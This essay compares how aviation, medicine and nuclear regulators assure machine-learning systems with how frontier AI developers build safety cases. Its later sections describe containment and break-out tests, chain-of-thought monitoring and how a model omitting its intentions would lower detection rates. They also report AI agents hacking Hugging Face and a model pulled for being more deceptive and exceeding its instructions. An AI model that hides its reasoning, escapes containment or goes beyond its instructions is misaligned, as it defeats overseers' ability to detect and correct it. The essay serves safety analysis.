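Developers of ordinary flight software trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which focuses on the data and the training process. The developer writes requirements for the data as well as for the function, shows that the data meet them, trains the network and tests it on separate data. The developer then tests the network again on the aircraft's computer, since converting it to run there can change its answers.

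The guidance covers networks that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for the same kinds of systems. SAE International and EUROCAE had been writing a matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019, but it was still a draft then.

The developer must also declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the domain might specify the distance, approach angle, visibility, height of the sun, runway width and rainfall.

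The operational design domain takes the place of a domain of validity, but it starts as a statement of intent rather than a result of experiments, and the data then have to justify it. Suppose the developer divides each of the six conditions into five ranges, which makes 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails less than 1 per cent of the time in each combination takes 299 failure-free tests per combination, or about 4.7 million images in total. Covering every pair of ranges from different conditions is far easier, because there are only 375 pairs, but a developer who stops there assumes that no failure depends on three or more conditions at once.

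The list of conditions may also be incomplete. Engineers know from physics which variables matter for heat transfer, but they have no theory showing that a runway detector depends only on the six listed conditions. It might also respond to a parallel road or a new style of lighting.

EASA expects the system to check in flight that it is inside its domain. The aircraft can measure its distance and approach angle and alert the pilots when either is out of range, but it cannot check for a condition that nobody listed. Reactor operators, by contrast, can judge the state of the core from a few familiar measurements.

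### Context of use for medicines

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the US, published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that support decisions about drugs. The guidance sets out seven steps, in which the company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. As in VVUQ 40, the risk depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

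One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants to use a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high on both counts, because the model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume. A mistake could still harm a patient, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so less depends on the model.

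If the evidence falls short, the company can give the model a smaller role, collect more data, add other controls or change the model. The draft sets no general threshold for adequate evidence. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which are less specific than the draft.

This approach still matches evidence to a decision, as engineers do, but the models are different. A simulation of an artificial knee is built on the laws of mechanics, which hold in every hospital, whereas a network trained on patient records may have learned patterns that hold only where doctors order certain tests. Much of the evidence the draft calls for therefore concerns whether the data are relevant and reliable.

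For medical devices, the FDA can also approve a plan for future changes in advance. A manufacturer may then retrain a network within the plan's limits and run the tests the plan specifies, without applying again each time. Reactor analysts freeze their code, but the device rule relies on repeating the tests, which works only if the tests would catch any faults the retraining introduced.

### Nuclear principles and a trial safety case

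*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out principles that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators agree on. It states that these principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator's approval does not bind the others.

The principles sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently they act. The hardest case is a system whose failure could affect safety and whose output nobody has time to check. But a tool that only gives advice can also do harm. If an AI system wrongly recommends less turbine maintenance, the turbine may trip more often, causing more reactor shutdowns and putting extra demands on the protection system.

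Existing nuclear standards were not written for AI, so the regulators want operators to apply them as far as they can, identify the gaps and manage the remaining risk. They prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, and suggest pairing AI with simpler systems that prevent its unknown failures from causing harm. Where a failure would have very severe consequences, they expect AI to be very hard to justify until there are better ways to verify it.

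British regulators had already tried this with mock safety cases. In ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, regulators and industry discussed using AI to predict defects in plant structures and to control robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material. The consultancy Adelard wrote the cases for these uses. Each claimed that the requirements were sufficient to make the system safe, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them.

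The participants found it hard to substantiate an AI system's reliability, so they looked for other evidence, such as whether it met its functional requirements. They recommended benchmark tests to indicate where the system works, a hazard analysis for each way of using it, and gradual deployment. They also said that an operator who moves a system to a new task should assume the old training data are no longer adequate, a stricter rule than most of the engineers in the earlier accidents followed. These findings are not formal regulatory positions.

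Conventional evidence can still rule out some hazards in the glovebox example. The participants' list of evidence included a comparison between the greatest force the arms could exert and the force the box could withstand. If the motors cannot push harder than 300 newtons and the panels withstand 800, the robot will not break a panel by pushing on it, whatever the network outputs. Engineers would have to deal separately with other hazards, such as a sharp tool or the robot placing two containers of fissile material too close together.

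### What developers of general-purpose models rely on

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases for training in September 2026, two months after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases as one of its processes by November.

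The simplest evidence is a capability test showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases could start from such evidence and turn to safeguards as models improved. Models now seem capable enough at cyberattacks to require that change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its highest danger level. OpenAI held back its largest training run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. This approach assumes that results from smaller models hold for larger ones, but some of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier found consistent misalignment only in the largest models.

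Behavioural tests examine what a model does when it could misbehave, and developers do act on the results. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. But tests can miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When staff began using it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

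Because OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment, it depends heavily on containment and monitoring during training. It runs frontier training without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Like conventional tests, these have a clear result, because a model either reaches the internet or does not. They support a claim about the next model only if the models trying to break out are about as capable as that model will be.

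Expert judgement connects all this evidence to a decision. OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Reactor licensing also relies on expert judgement, but analysts there can check much of it against experiments.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover threats, evidence, safeguards and overall risk. The piece describes the policy behind them as so flexible that outsiders mainly have to trust the company. Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 judged the risk very low but not negligible. A reviewer cannot check that wording against a numerical target, the way an aviation regulator can check a failure rate against one in a billion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that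 some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of safeguards.

| Conventional ingredient | EASA | FDA | Nuclear regulators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely stated use | Kept | Kept | Kept | Replaced by stages: research, internal use, release |
| Domain of validity | Replaced by a declared domain and data that cover it | Replaced by data relevant to the context of use | Replaced by benchmark tests and a fresh look at the data for each new task | Replaced by tests of selected behaviours |
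| Theory that predicts untested behaviour | Replaced by statistical evidence | Not required | Kept for the equipment around the network | Dropped |
| Frozen model | Kept | Kept, except for changes planned in advance | Depends on how much the system goes on learning | Impossible during training |
| Independent protection | Kept | Kept, as other evidence or controls | Kept | Kept, as sandboxes and monitors |

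### One claim and the prediction behind it

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that one assessor, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

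The fourth claim is worth tracing because the third depends on it. Much of the evidence for it comes from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Researchers can give a model a task designed to elicit cheating, then measure how often a monitor detects the cheating from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's guidelines also protect this evidence during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training does not teach a model to hide its intentions, and developers should store the records where nobody can alter them.

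Suppose the monitor catches 495 of 500 staged attempts, or 99 per cent. To use this figure in a safety case, OpenAI must predict that a model attempting subversion on its own initiative, during real work, will reveal its intention in its reasoning as often as it did in the staged attempts. If the model leaves its intention out half the time, and its actions look innocent, the monitor will catch only about half of the real attempts.

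The strength of the third claim depends on that detection rate. Suppose a model made 20 attempts during internal use. A monitor with an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt would miss all 20 about once in a million times. If that chance were 10 per cent, the monitor would miss them all 12 per cent of the time, and a clean record would be weak evidence.

Inspectors who measure their detection rate on cracked test specimens can check it by cutting up retired parts and counting the cracks they missed. OpenAI has no equivalent way to find every attempt its monitors missed, although assessors can search old records with better tools. OpenAI's guidelines also tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run, but this too depends on detecting when they do.

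Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

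### The dispute over frontier safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby think the difficulties begin long before anyone tests the model. They describe critical-systems engineering as eight steps: describing the environment, stating what the system must do, analysing hazards, setting safety requirements, checking that these cover the hazards, specifying the design, verifying it and writing the assurance case. Specification and verification are difficult for any learned system because nobody understands well enough how it works. General-purpose models also make the first five steps difficult, because their developers don't know where people will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the available methods "lack theories that would allow behaviours to be adequately assured".

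In 2024 they also complained that companies relied on weak methods such as red-teaming in their safety frameworks, and tried to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself without adding independent safeguards. OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors partly address that complaint, but the theory is still missing, as the prediction about hidden reasoning shows.

Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases could help but think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the established practice. In established industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Much of the work on frontier AI instead uses safety cases to judge whether a finished model is fit to release. They also found a published example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument for why the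 evidence was enough.

OpenAI's September guidelines move closer to the position of Feakins and colleagues by requiring documentation before training continues, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not the earlier choice of architecture and data or later deployment. Feakins and colleagues also object to the suggestion that evidence about a developer's culture matters only for less capable systems. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, would probably agree. After resigning, he argued in October 2026 that the company's problem was its culture, not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

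Others defend incomplete safety cases as a way to find out what is missing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, meant its 2024 safety case sketches to map uncertainties and open problems, and did not expect them to justify high confidence. It expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. Buhl and colleagues likewise treat the method as immature but worth developing. Tracing Apollo's claims supports this view, because it shows that two of the four depend on the same quantity, the detection rate for unprompted attempts.

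However, a document that exposes gaps well may still be a poor basis for approving a release. The experts in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* expected convincing safety cases for some catastrophic risks but thought comprehensive ones unlikely for at least four years. They saw the largest gaps in methodology, basic science and technical safety, and disagreed about whether safety cases should be a priority.

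Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm how developers reason, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. A team that has to argue that its model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long criticised such "paper safety", and that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. thezvi supports OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can omit the most important one.

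The reply from safety engineering is right about good practice, but the name "safety case" could still mislead. Feakins and colleagues concede that the main reason for using safety cases in AI is their record in other industries, and that this reason disappears if the techniques behind that record do not carry over to AI. Hazard analysis, independent review and defence in depth can carry over now, but nobody has yet found a replacement for general-purpose models for the validated predictions that reactor and aircraft safety cases depend on.
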